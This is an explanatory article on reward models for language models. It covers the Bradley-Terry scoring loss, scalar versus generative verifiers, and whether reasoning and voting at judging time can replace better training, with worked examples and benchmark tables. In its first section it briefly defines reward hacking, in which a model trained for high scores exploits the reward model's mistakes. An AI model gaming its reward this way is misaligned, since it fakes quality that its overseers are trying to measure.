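# Generative Verifiers and Bradley-Terry Reward Models: Can Test-Time Compute Replace Better Training?

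## Reward models and the Bradley-Terry score

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers. It takes a prompt and an answer as input, and in the most common design it returns one number, higher for better answers. Developers use reward models because qualities such as helpfulness and tact are very hard to write down as a formula, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers train the reward model on many of these comparisons so that it can score new answers. Researchers call a reward model a verifier when it assesses only whether an answer is correct, as in most mathematics. A "judge" is any model that assesses answers, whether it was trained or only prompted to do so.

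Most reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A Bradley-Terry reward model processes an answer once and outputs a score, without writing any text. A newer design, the generative verifier, writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so it can use more computation when judging. It is still unclear how far that extra computation can make up for a smaller model, poorer data or a weaker training method.

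### What reward models are for

The older use is training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method of that name (RLHF for short) in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally they let the language model generate answers, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the goal of this last step as maximising

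average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the language model π generates, and r is the reward model. The KL term measures how far π has drifted from π₀, the model it started as, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that drift. The penalty is included because reward models make mistakes, and training for high scores tends to produce answers that exploit those mistakes, a problem called reward hacking.

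Reinforcement learning does not always need a learned reward model. In mathematics and programming, a rule can often check the final answer, and training with such rule-based rewards is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classes these rewards separately from learned ones.

The other main use of a reward model, best-of-N selection, leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. This fails if none of the N answers is good, or if the reward model gives a bad answer the highest score when a good one is available.

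To measure a reward model, researchers usually collect prompts that each come with one better and one worse answer, and count how often the better one gets the higher score:

accuracy = (pairs in which r(x, better) > r(x, worse)) / (all pairs)

Coin-flipping gets 50%. Four benchmarks recur in the literature:

- RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced, has pairs from chat, reasoning and safety, many of them with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug or a wrong fact.
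- RM-Bench takes both answers from the same strong model and plants subtle errors in the worse one. Its makers, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, also vary length and formatting, to find out whether a wrong answer in a more attractive style wins.
- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has one part that measures agreement with human preferences and another that measures whether the reward model picks out correct answers.
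- RMB uses prompts from real people and includes best-of-N comparisons among more than two answers.

The descriptions of PPE and RMB come from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a harder successor to the first benchmark. Most questions in the new benchmark offer four answers, only one of them right, so guessing gets 25% on those, and leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Across 113 reward models, benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models selected from 16 candidates in best-of-N. The link with reinforcement learning results was much looser. When language models were trained with 17 different reward models, the results were all about equally good above a middling benchmark score. Reward models built on a different base model from the language model being trained did badly even when their benchmark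 scores were high. Pairwise accuracy is therefore decent evidence of how well a reward model selects answers, but rather weak evidence of how well it works for training.

### From preferences to a score

Bradley and Terry gave every competitor a positive strength w and set the probability that A beats B to A's share of the total:

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times out of four. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength, so that w = exp(r) and the score r can be any number, positive or negative. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

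P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show which assumptions about annotators produce this curve. They assume that every answer has a fixed true value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and picks the one with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution gives an older model by Thurstone instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds three assumptions: preferences are transitive, one number captures them,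 and the comparisons are independent of each other. It also notes that real preference data often violate these conditions.

Scoring answers also differs from ranking players in how many comparisons each item gets. Sun and colleagues describe a public chatbot ranking with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. That is over 26,000 per model, which is plenty to estimate a separate strength for each. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in a single comparison, and the answers that matter later have never been compared. Developers therefore train a neural network to compute scores from the text instead of estimating each answer's score separately, and they use the comparisons to fit the network's parameters.

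The fitting uses maximum likelihood: choose the parameters that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For one pair, with a chosen and a rejected answer, that means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Training averages this over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

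If answer A has a score of 2.0 and answer B has a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5. σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the model predicts that 82% of annotators would choose A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the annotator chose B, the model gave that choice a probability of only 0.18, and the loss is 1.70.

The size of the loss's slope equals one minus the probability of the recorded choice. The pair with A chosen therefore pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.18, while the reversed pair pushes them together with a force of 0.82, about four and a half times as hard, so one mistaken label can offset several correct ones. If 82 of 100 annotators prefer A, the two forces balance at a difference of 1.5. A Bradley-Terry score difference therefore measures how consistently people prefer one answer, not necessarily how much better it is. If everyone agrees that adding a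 trivial typo makes an answer worse, the fitted difference will be large.

Accuracy does not measure these magnitudes. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a real reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one scored 4.48, a copy with one wrong word ("entanglement" for "superposition") scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer beats its wrong copy with a probability of only 0.502, but an accuracy test would count this as a full success. The longer wrong answer beats the correct one with a probability of 0.54.

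### Only differences between scores mean anything

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves their difference at 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. The two sets of scores therefore fit the data equally well. Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes the standard remedy, which is to add a constraint that makes the scores unique, such as requiring them to sum to zero.

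The freedom is larger in reward modelling, because both answers in a pair normally belong to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt gives an equally good fit. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better, and no particular score separates right answers from wrong ones. This is harmless in best-of-N, where all N candidates share a prompt, and in the RLHF objective above, where a constant per prompt changes the average reward by the same amount whatever answers the language model gives. But if several reward models are combined and each has its own constants, the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

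Sometimes no set of scores fits the data. Suppose 82% of people prefer A to B and 82% prefer B to C. The score difference is then 1.5 for each pair, so the difference between A and C must be 3.0, and the formula gives 95% for A over C. If people are evenly split between A and C, or prefer C, no three scores can reproduce all three preference rates. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that an exact Bradley-Terry score exists only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Training on data that fail this test still yields scores, but they are a compromise among conflicting preferences. Neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network with the same scalar output would help.

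### One forward pass, one number

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The final layer produces a hidden state for each token, which is a list of numbers that encodes the token and everything before it. An ordinary language model feeds the last token's hidden state into an output layer, called the language-modelling head, which computes one value for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these values to draw the next token.

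To make a reward model, developers replace that output layer with one that has a single output, the scalar head. In the standard design that Lambert sets out, the head multiplies the hidden state h of the answer's last token by a list of learned weights v and adds up the result, with a constant b:

r(x, y) = v · h + b

During training, the same network scores both answers in a pair, the loss compares the two scores, and the resulting updates adjust the head and normally the layers beneath it. The reward model starts as a trained language model, so it inherits that model's knowledge of the subject. But it has to score each answer in a single forward pass, one trip of the text through the layers, without writing out intermediate steps. If checking an answer takes six steps of algebra, the network has to carry them out inside its layers or find some cue that usually goes with correct algebra.

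Scoring the same answer again with a scalar reward model also gains nothing. The model samples no tokens, so the same weights applied to the same text give the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences. If answer A scores 2.0, scoring it 32 times gives 2.0 each time, and the average is still 2.0. Voting, which means taking the majority, sum or average of several judgements of the same answer, needs judgements that can differ. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in statistical terms in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*: the standard Bradley-Terry likelihood contains no random intermediate step. When a judge samples written reasoning before scoring, that adds a random step and changes the form of the likelihood.

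Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) claim in *Generative Verifiers* that discriminative verifiers, their term for scalar ones, cannot use extra computation at judging time to become more accurate. This is true of scoring an answer repeatedly with the same model. But one can also train several reward models and average their scores, as Eisenstein and colleagues did on a large scale, with 25 models for each task and model size. Two models from separate pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Averaging made the scores more robust but did not remove errors common to all the models. An ensemble like this uses extra computation at judging time, but every member also needs its own training run, so it is at least partly a way of adding more training.

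### Two losses that both produce scalar judges

A scalar head does not have to come from preference pairs. If the training data consist of single answers with the label "correct" or "incorrect", the usual loss is binary cross-entropy. It treats σ(r) as the probability that the answer is correct:

loss = −log σ(r) for a correct answer, −log(1 − σ(r)) for an incorrect one

The network can be identical to a Bradley-Terry model, and people call both of them discriminative reward models. But they learn different things. Let answer A from the earlier example be correct and B incorrect, and shift the two scores up or down together:

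| Score of A (correct) | Score of B (incorrect) | Bradley-Terry loss | Cross-entropy loss, A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.13 + 0.97 = 1.10 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.20 | 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.77 |
| 102.0 | 100.5 | 0.20 | 0.00 + 100.50 = 100.50 |

The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in every row. Cross-entropy penalises the first row because B, a wrong answer, has a positive score, equivalent to a 62% probability of being correct. Cross-entropy ties the scores to a fixed zero point, so one can compare answers to different problems or reject every candidate when none scores above a threshold.

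The choice of loss is separate from the choice of labels. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) had labels for correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems but still used the Bradley-Terry loss, comparing every correct solution in a batch with every incorrect one. Lambert counts a model trained on such pairs as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Because this loss learns from the contrast between correct and incorrect solutions, Montgomery and colleagues discarded every problem whose ten sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, though cross-entropy could have used them.

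The difference between cross-entropy classifiers and Bradley-Terry models affects how to read some of the best-known results in the field. Zhang and colleagues found that generative verifiers beat discriminative ones, but their discriminative baseline was a cross-entropy classifier. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of verifier in 14 subject areas and found a generative one the most robust overall, but its discriminative verifiers were also cross-entropy classifiers. Neither result tests generative verifiers against the Bradley-Terry loss. Feng and colleagues did include a standard Bradley-Terry model among their baselines, and they report that it frequently beat judges trained to reason with existing reinforcement learning recipes.

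Changing only the loss might not change the outcome much. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used for selection only has to put answers in the right order, and that a classifier trained on answers one at a time can do this about as well as a Bradley-Terry model. They ran more than 12,000 experiments comparing such models under different conditions. However, their classifier learned from wins and losses in preference pairs, not from labels of correctness, so the experiments do not settle the matter for verifiers. A generative verifier's win over a cross-entropy classifier is therefore only suggestive evidence that it would also beat a Bradley-Terry model.

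### Test-time compute and the three claims

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when it runs, rather than during training. The simplest way to use more of it is to let the model write a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the final answer. Each token of reasoning takes another forward pass, which can build on the tokens before it. A second way is to sample several times.

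For problems with a definite answer, repeated sampling does not require a judge. Self-consistency generates N solutions and takes the most common final answer. It works when correct solutions agree and incorrect ones reach different answers, but fails when most solutions share one wrong answer. Best-of-N can in principle select a correct answer that appears only once, but it can also select a lone wrong answer that happens to get a high score, and more candidates create more chances for this.

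Sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency, can be more accurate than choosing a solution with a verifier. Montgomery and colleagues tested a language model with 32 billion parameters on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. A single solution was right 51.9% of the time. With 32 solutions per problem, the one their small scalar verifier rated best was right 60.8% of the time, while the most common answer was right 66.6% of the time. Any verifier, scalar or generative, therefore has to be compared with self-consistency as well as with a single attempt.

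In these examples the extra computation goes into producing answers. A generative verifier makes it possible to put it into judging them, through longer reasoning about each answer, through several judgements and a vote, or both. The idea that this can replace better training combines three claims, which are easy to run together:

- (a) Extra computation improves a given judge.
- (b) It brings that judge level with a larger or better-trained one.
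- (c) It does so at no greater total cost.

An invented example shows how (a) and (b) can be true while (c) is false. Suppose a small generative judge picks the better of two answers 70% of the time with one judgement, and 75% of the time when 32 judgements vote. Then (a) is true. If a judge ten times as large also reaches 75% with a single judgement, (b) is true as well. But compute per token grows roughly in proportion to model size, so with reasoning of equal length, the 32 small judgements use about three times as much compute as the single large one, and (c) is false. If eight votes had been enough, the small judge would have used slightly less compute than the large one. On a plot of accuracy against compute, a Bradley-Terry model is a single point, while a generative judge is a curve.

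The "better training" in (b) can mean a larger model, with more parameters to store knowledge and more computation in each pass. It can also mean better preference data, with more pairs, harder pairs, or fewer of the wrong labels that affect the loss so strongly. Or it can mean a better training algorithm, such as reinforcement learning that rewards a judge for reaching the right verdict instead of training it to imitate written examples. Extra sampling might match the gains from one of these and fall well short of the gains from another.

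Total cost in (c) includes training, which developers pay for once, and extra votes, which they pay for at every judgement. Someone who needs a few thousand answers checked may never recover the cost of training a larger judge. In reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score every answer the language model generates over the whole run, so training a larger judge can easily be cheaper than paying for extra votes.

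## Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A large language model (LLM) can judge answers without extra training. The user gives the model a question and an answer, and asks it to explain what is right and wrong with the answer before giving a verdict. This method is called LLM-as-a-judge. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Lianmin Zheng and colleagues. They reported in 2023 that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agree with each other.

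These prompted judges still generally did worse than trained scalar models at picking the better of two answers, as Ankner, Paul and colleagues noted in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024). Between August and October 2024, three groups tried to combine the advantages of both by training judges to write out their reasoning. Zhang and colleagues worked on correctness in mathematics, and the other two groups worked mainly on human-style preferences.

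### A verdict read from one token

Zhang and colleagues started with a verifier that writes no reasoning at all. It keeps the ordinary output layer of a language model. After the problem and the candidate solution, the prompt asks "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The score is the probability of one of them:

r(x, y) = P("Yes" | problem x, solution y, question)

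Training is ordinary next-token prediction, with "Yes" as the target after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one. Half of the training solutions are correct. Using the probability of "Yes" instead of the word gives a graded score, so best-of-N can rank two solutions that would both get a "Yes".

This changes less than it seems to. The output layer computes a value for each token by multiplying the hidden state h by a list of weights w for that token. If nearly all the probability falls on the two words, then

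P("Yes") ≈ σ(w(Yes) · h − w(No) · h) = σ((w(Yes) − w(No)) · h)

A verdict read from the "Yes" and "No" tokens is equivalent to a scalar head with weights v = w(Yes) − w(No), and the next-token loss becomes the binary cross-entropy that discriminative verifiers already use. The main difference is that these weights come from pretraining, so the model can already partly predict when "Yes" follows such a question. One would therefore expect the two designs to perform about equally, and Zhang and colleagues found the token verdict comparable to the discriminative verifier on some tasks and slightly better on others. Like a scalar score, the probability of "Yes" is the same on every pass, so voting over repeated passes cannot help.

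### Reasoning before the verdict

The version behind the paper's main results checks the solution in writing first. The prompt ends with "Let's verify step by step", and the model writes a rationale v, which goes through the solution line by line. Then comes the same yes/no question, and the score is again the probability of "Yes":

r(x, y) = P("Yes" | x, y, v, question), with v sampled from the verifier itself

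The score now depends on which rationale the model happened to sample. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample K rationales for each solution and average the results:

r_K(x, y) = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_K) / K

where P₁ is the probability of "Yes" after the first rationale, and so on. They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. A rationale that ends at 0.95 therefore adds more than one that ends at 0.6. Unless they state otherwise, K is 32. The purpose is to let sound rationales outweigh the occasional faulty one.

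### The cable subscription problem

The paper's first example is a grade-school word problem. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but bundling them takes 20% off. The task is to work out how much Tim saves by switching.

The bundle costs 0.8 × ($10 + $10) = $16. With Netflix he pays $26, so he saves $34. The candidate solution does not account for the word "each". It calculates the bundle price as 0.8 × $10 = $8, which gives a total of $18 and savings of $42. Every step after the misreading is consistent, so the solution looks correct.

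The discriminative verifier gave the solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier accepted the first two steps ($60 for cable, $10 for Netflix) but marked the third as incorrect, because the two services cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it. It then reworked the remaining steps, reached $34 and answered "No". Its average score was 0.0015. If that is an average over 32 rationales, the 32 probabilities add up to about 0.05, so every rationale must have rejected the solution.

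The rationale also shows how the verifier checks a solution. Under the faulty steps, it wrote "Expected Answer" and then a corrected calculation, although it had no reference answer. It seems to have learned this from its training examples, whose writer had a correct solution. In effect, the verifier solves the problem again and compares its solution with the one it is checking. If it generally works this way, it should be least reliable on problems it cannot solve.

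Some of the other published examples are messier. In one, an ice cream parlour gives a free scoop with every two, scoops cost $1.50, and Erin has $6. She can buy four scoops and get two free, for a total of six. The candidate solution gives three, and the discriminative verifier scored it 0.9973. The generative verifier correctly rejected the solution, but its rationale reached six scoops in one line and gave the answer as four in the next. In another example, from competition mathematics, the printed rationale found the algebra mistake, but the average score was 0.438, so many of the other rationales must have leaned towards accepting the solution. The paper uses most of these cases to show the generative verifier catching errors that the discriminative one missed, but they don't show how often that happens.

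### Where the training rationales came from

To learn to write rationales, the verifier needs examples of good ones. Human-written checks are expensive, so Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, to write them for the mathematics problems. The obvious filter, keeping every rationale whose verdict matches the known label, is weak because a guess is right half the time, so many worthless rationales pass.

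To fix this, they gave Gemini a reference solution, which is another model-written solution with the correct final answer, and asked it to use the reference to find any mistake. They then filtered by verdict as before. They also dropped all rationales for a solution unless more than half agreed with the automatic answer checker, since the checker sometimes fails to recognise a right answer and some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning. They used the reference solution only to generate rationales and never gave it to the verifier, so the verifier has to learn to check solutions without one.

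The reference solutions significantly improved the verifier. Training on several rationales per solution also helped, perhaps because the rationales contain different errors, so the verifier is less likely to learn any one error.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the same model to solve problems:

total loss = loss on verifying + λ × loss on writing correct solutions

with λ set to 1/4 for grade-school mathematics. Adding the solving task improved verification on every task they tried, with and without written reasoning, though too much of it did harm. Training on written checks also made the models better at producing solutions.

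### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues trained their verifiers mainly on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, using about 7,200 for training and 1,300 for testing. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions to be checked. The verifiers were Gemma models, Google's smaller open models, with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters. The same verifiers were then tested, with no further training, on 500 competition problems from the harder MATH collection and on the mathematics subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Two string puzzles, joining the last letters of words and sorting words alphabetically, served as an ideal case because a program could write flawless rationales for them.

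They compared the generative verifier with self-consistency and with three other judges:

- The discriminative verifier is a Gemma model trained as a cross-entropy classifier.
- The prompted judge is an untrained model that writes 32 rationales and takes the majority verdict. For mathematics it was Gemini 1.0 Pro itself.
- The DPO verifier comes from direct preference optimization, which trains a language model to make correct solutions more probable than incorrect ones. The probability of the whole solution then serves as its score.

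The abstract of the published version by Zhang and colleagues gives the headline results: from 5% to 45.3% on the string puzzles, from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH. The lower number in each pair is the accuracy of a single attempt with no verifier. These gains therefore include everything that best-of-N with any decent verifier would bring. The results on MMLU show how much the generative verifier added:

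| MMLU subject | Single attempt | Discriminative verifier | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

In high-school mathematics, the generative verifier raised accuracy by 23.9 points and the discriminative verifier raised it by 22.6. In college mathematics, the gains were 8.5 and 5.4 points. Written reasoning helped most on the subjects furthest from the training problems, but even there the discriminative verifier achieved more than half of the generative verifier's gain.

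Two of the paper's other measures make the advantage look larger. On MATH, the generative verifier needed 6.4 times fewer candidate solutions to match the discriminative verifier's result with 32, which means about five. But it wrote 32 rationales for each of those five, a cost that this measure ignores. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues express the gain as a share of what was still possible:

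Δ = (generative − discriminative) / (oracle − discriminative)

The oracle is a perfect verifier, which solves every problem that has at least one correct candidate. Suppose the discriminative verifier solves 90% of problems, the generative verifier 92% and the oracle 95%. Then an improvement of two percentage points gives a Δ of 40%.

The generative verifiers beat the discriminative ones at all three Gemma sizes, but both kinds improved as the models grew, so written reasoning did not remove the benefit of a larger model. Each trained Gemma verifier also beat the prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, although Gemini is a more capable model and wrote the same number of rationales, 32 per solution. This suggests that training helps and that sampling does not make up for a lack of it.

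These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, 93.4% on GSM8K was higher than the scores of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but grade-school problems no longer challenge leading models. There was little room for improvement even in the original experiments, and weighting self-consistency by the verifier's scores raised the result only to 93.5%.

### Which change earned the gain

Zhang and colleagues made three changes to the discriminative verifier at once: their verifier gives its verdict as a token, it writes out its reasoning first, and its final score is an average over many samples.

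The token verdict seems to have contributed little. On its own, it was at best slightly better than the discriminative verifier, and by default it also benefited from joint training on solving problems.

Writing out the reasoning and averaging over several rationales both improved results. In college mathematics, a single rationale per solution could beat the discriminative verifier's 53.0%, and averaging 32 rationales raised the result to 56.1%. On GSM8K, averaging two rationales was enough to beat a single rationale written by always choosing the most likely next token.

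However, the reasoning verifier also had richer training data. It learned from several written checks per solution, produced by a more capable model that was given a correct answer, while the discriminative verifier learned from one label per solution. Some of the apparent gain from test-time compute may therefore come from the better data. Training a verifier on the same written checks and then making it answer without reasoning first would test this, but the paper has no such experiment.

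Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, separated reading the probabilities from writing the reasoning, in judges that had no such training. They asked several models to score answers from 1 to 9. They then either took the most likely score or averaged all nine scores, weighted by their probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, accuracy on RewardBench was:

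| | With a written explanation first | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Average score | 72.7% | 79.3% |

Wang and colleagues found that averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, beat taking the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons across all their models and settings. With averaging, judges that scored answers did better without explaining first in 30 of 40 comparisons. The researchers suggest that once a model has written one line of argument, its probability concentrates on the score that argument supports. When the 8B model explained first, the spread of its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.101 to 0.060.

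When the judges had to name the better of two answers, however, writing an explanation usually helped the smaller models, sometimes by a very large margin. Prometheus-2-7B, an open model built for judging, scored 75.4% on one benchmark with an explanation and 33.4% without one. Given both results, a written explanation does not reliably improve an untrained judge. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by training the verifier to reason and by averaging over many rationales, which can restore some of the spread that a single rationale removes.

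### A written critique with a scalar head

Ankner and colleagues' design gives a cleaner test of written reasoning, because the judge and its baseline both output a Bradley-Terry score. The judge has two heads on the same network. The language-modelling head generates a critique c of the answer, and the scalar head then takes the prompt x, the answer y and the critique and outputs a score r(x, y, c). The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) calls such models semi-scalar, to distinguish them from purely scalar and purely generative ones.

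Training takes three steps. The model first learns to imitate critiques from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger model. It then writes its own critiques for all the training answers, and these replace the imported ones. Finally, the scalar head learns from preference pairs with the usual loss, now with the critiques included:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen, c₁) − r(x, rejected, c₂)) + λ × (loss on writing the critiques)

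On RewardBench, this raised average accuracy by 4.65 points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points with 70 billion. In the chat and safety categories, the 8-billion model with critiques beat the 70-billion model without them. That supports claim (b), that extra computation can let a judge match a larger one, but only in two of the four categories. The large model's critiques were also extra training material that the ordinary reward model did not get, a complication shared with Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

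The gains were smaller when the reward models selected answers. Ankner and colleagues had each one choose the best of 16 answers to difficult user requests and compared the chosen answers with those of a stronger model. Critiques raised the win rate by 1.84 points at the smaller size and 0.89 at the larger.

The scalar head needed to learn from its own model's critiques instead of the imported ones. When it learned from the 405-billion-parameter model's critiques and then had to use its own model's weaker ones, average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.03 at 70 billion. At 8 billion, the loss was larger than the gain from critiques, so the judge would have done better without them. In the best-of-16 test, both sizes would have done better without critiques.

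Sampling several critiques and averaging their scores raised accuracy only in the reasoning category, by at most 0.70 and 0.49 points, and did not improve best-of-N results. Almost all of the improvement in this design therefore came from training the model to write critiques and having it write just one.

*MM-RLHF* (2025) later applied the design to models that handle images as well as text, using a critique head and a scoring head to judge their answers. Training the critique head directly on the annotators' short notes brought no significant improvement, so the developers expanded the notes into fuller explanations before training on them.

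### Judges trained on preference pairs

Mahan and colleagues dropped the scalar score entirely. Their judge sees both answers in one prompt and replies with the letter of the better one. A pairwise judge does not have to give each answer a fixed value, so it can represent preferences that run in a circle, which no Bradley-Terry score can fit. The researchers started every judge from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared several ways of training it:

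- The token judge learns to output the letter immediately.
- STaR-SFT, named after an earlier method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, has the judge write reasoning for each pair, keeps the cases that reach the right verdict and trains on those.
- STaR-DPO also uses the failures, by training the judge to prefer reasoning that led to a right verdict over reasoning that led to a wrong one.
- The rationalizer method tells a model which answer won, asks it to explain why, and trains the judge on the explanations.

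One set of judges was trained on UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the Bradley-Terry model, the token judge (which answers at once) and the STaR-DPO judge (which reasons in writing first) all scored about 73% or 74%. The STaR-SFT judge also reasons in writing but was trained with a simpler method. It scored 67.4%, no better than the 67.75% the untrained model got by reasoning in writing and voting. Reasoning in writing therefore gave no advantage on data like the training data.

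On RewardBench, which was new to all of them, STaR-DPO scored highest, at 81.9%. The token judge scored 78.9% and the Bradley-Terry model less than that. But the generative scores each came from a vote over 32 judgements. After the first of its three rounds of training, STaR-DPO scored 78.3% with one judgement and 81.3% with 32, so its lead over the token judge at that stage came entirely from voting.

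The results were very different after training on UltraInteract, a set of mathematics, programming and logic problems. The Bradley-Terry model scored about 94% on held-out pairs, ahead of STaR-DPO's 90.2%. But it did worse than chance on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which suggests that it had learned some cue peculiar to its training data. The token judge got 70.8% there, the untrained judge 76.6% and STaR-DPO 87.2%. Voting added only 4.9 points on RewardBench, far too little to explain STaR-DPO's 16-point lead over the token judge, so the written reasoning itself made a large difference on reasoning problems unlike those in training.

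The rationalizer method's results are harder to interpret. Its judges matched STaR-DPO on familiar data but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations were too unlike what the judge would write itself, which fits Ankner and colleagues' experience with critiques the judge did not write. Yet Zhang and colleagues also trained their verifiers on another model's text, and those verifiers transferred well to harder problems. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues gave the model writing that text a full correct solution, which helps it find actual errors, while the rationalizer was given only the winning answer's identity and could justify the result with almost any explanation.

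Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), two of whom were Mahan's co-authors, trained judges of creative writing with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using the preferences of a 32-billion-parameter judge as the standard. At every size, the judges that reasoned were more accurate than those that answered at once, but the judges that answered at once usually did better when used to train other models. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of training method, since the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning and the others by imitation. Training method made a large difference for a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters. It agreed with the standard 60.0% of the time when untrained, 60.7% after training with the STaR method, 64.7% after imitating the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model, and 83.2% after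 reinforcement learning.

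## What repeated sampling can correct

Mahan and colleagues' judges gained much more from voting than Ankner and colleagues' reward models gained from averaging several critiques. Voting can only correct mistakes that a judge makes on some attempts but not on others. If the judge makes the same mistake nearly every time, adding more votes won't correct it.

### The limit of voting

Suppose a judge compares two answers, and let p be the chance that one sampled judgement picks the right answer. p varies across comparisons. The same judge might have p = 0.95 when the wrong answer contains an obvious mistake and p = 0.3 when the wrong answer is more polished than the right one.

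As the judge casts more votes on a comparison, the share of right votes approaches p. The majority is then almost certain to be right if p is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if p is below it. Leaving aside exact ties,

accuracy with one vote = average of p over all comparisons

accuracy with unlimited votes = share of comparisons with p > 0.5

*Best-of-∞* (2025) defines the same kind of limit for votes on answers, and approximates it with an adaptive number of samples.

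The table shows how many of 100 hypothetical comparisons the judge gets right on average when 60 are easy (p = 0.9), 20 are hard (p = 0.6), and 20 are misleading (p = 0.3).

| | 1 vote | 3 votes | 9 votes | 31 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy (p = 0.9) | 54.0 | 58.3 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 60 |
| 20 hard (p = 0.6) | 12.0 | 13.0 | 14.7 | 17.4 | 20 |
| 20 misleading (p = 0.3) | 6.0 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
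| All 100 | 72.0 | 75.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 80 |
| All 100, if training lifts the misleading ones to p = 0.6 | 78.0 | 84.2 | 89.3 | 94.9 | 100 |

Voting makes the judge worse on the misleading comparisons. It gets six of them right by luck with one vote and none with unlimited votes. This loss cancels much of the gain on the hard comparisons, so going from 3 votes to 31 adds only two points overall.

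Training the judge on the misleading comparisons raises its score by six points with a single vote and by 20 points in the limit of many votes. The untrained judge needs about 40 votes to match one vote from the trained judge, and its score never exceeds 80, however many votes are used. Voting can add 22 points to the trained judge's score but only eight to the untrained judge's.

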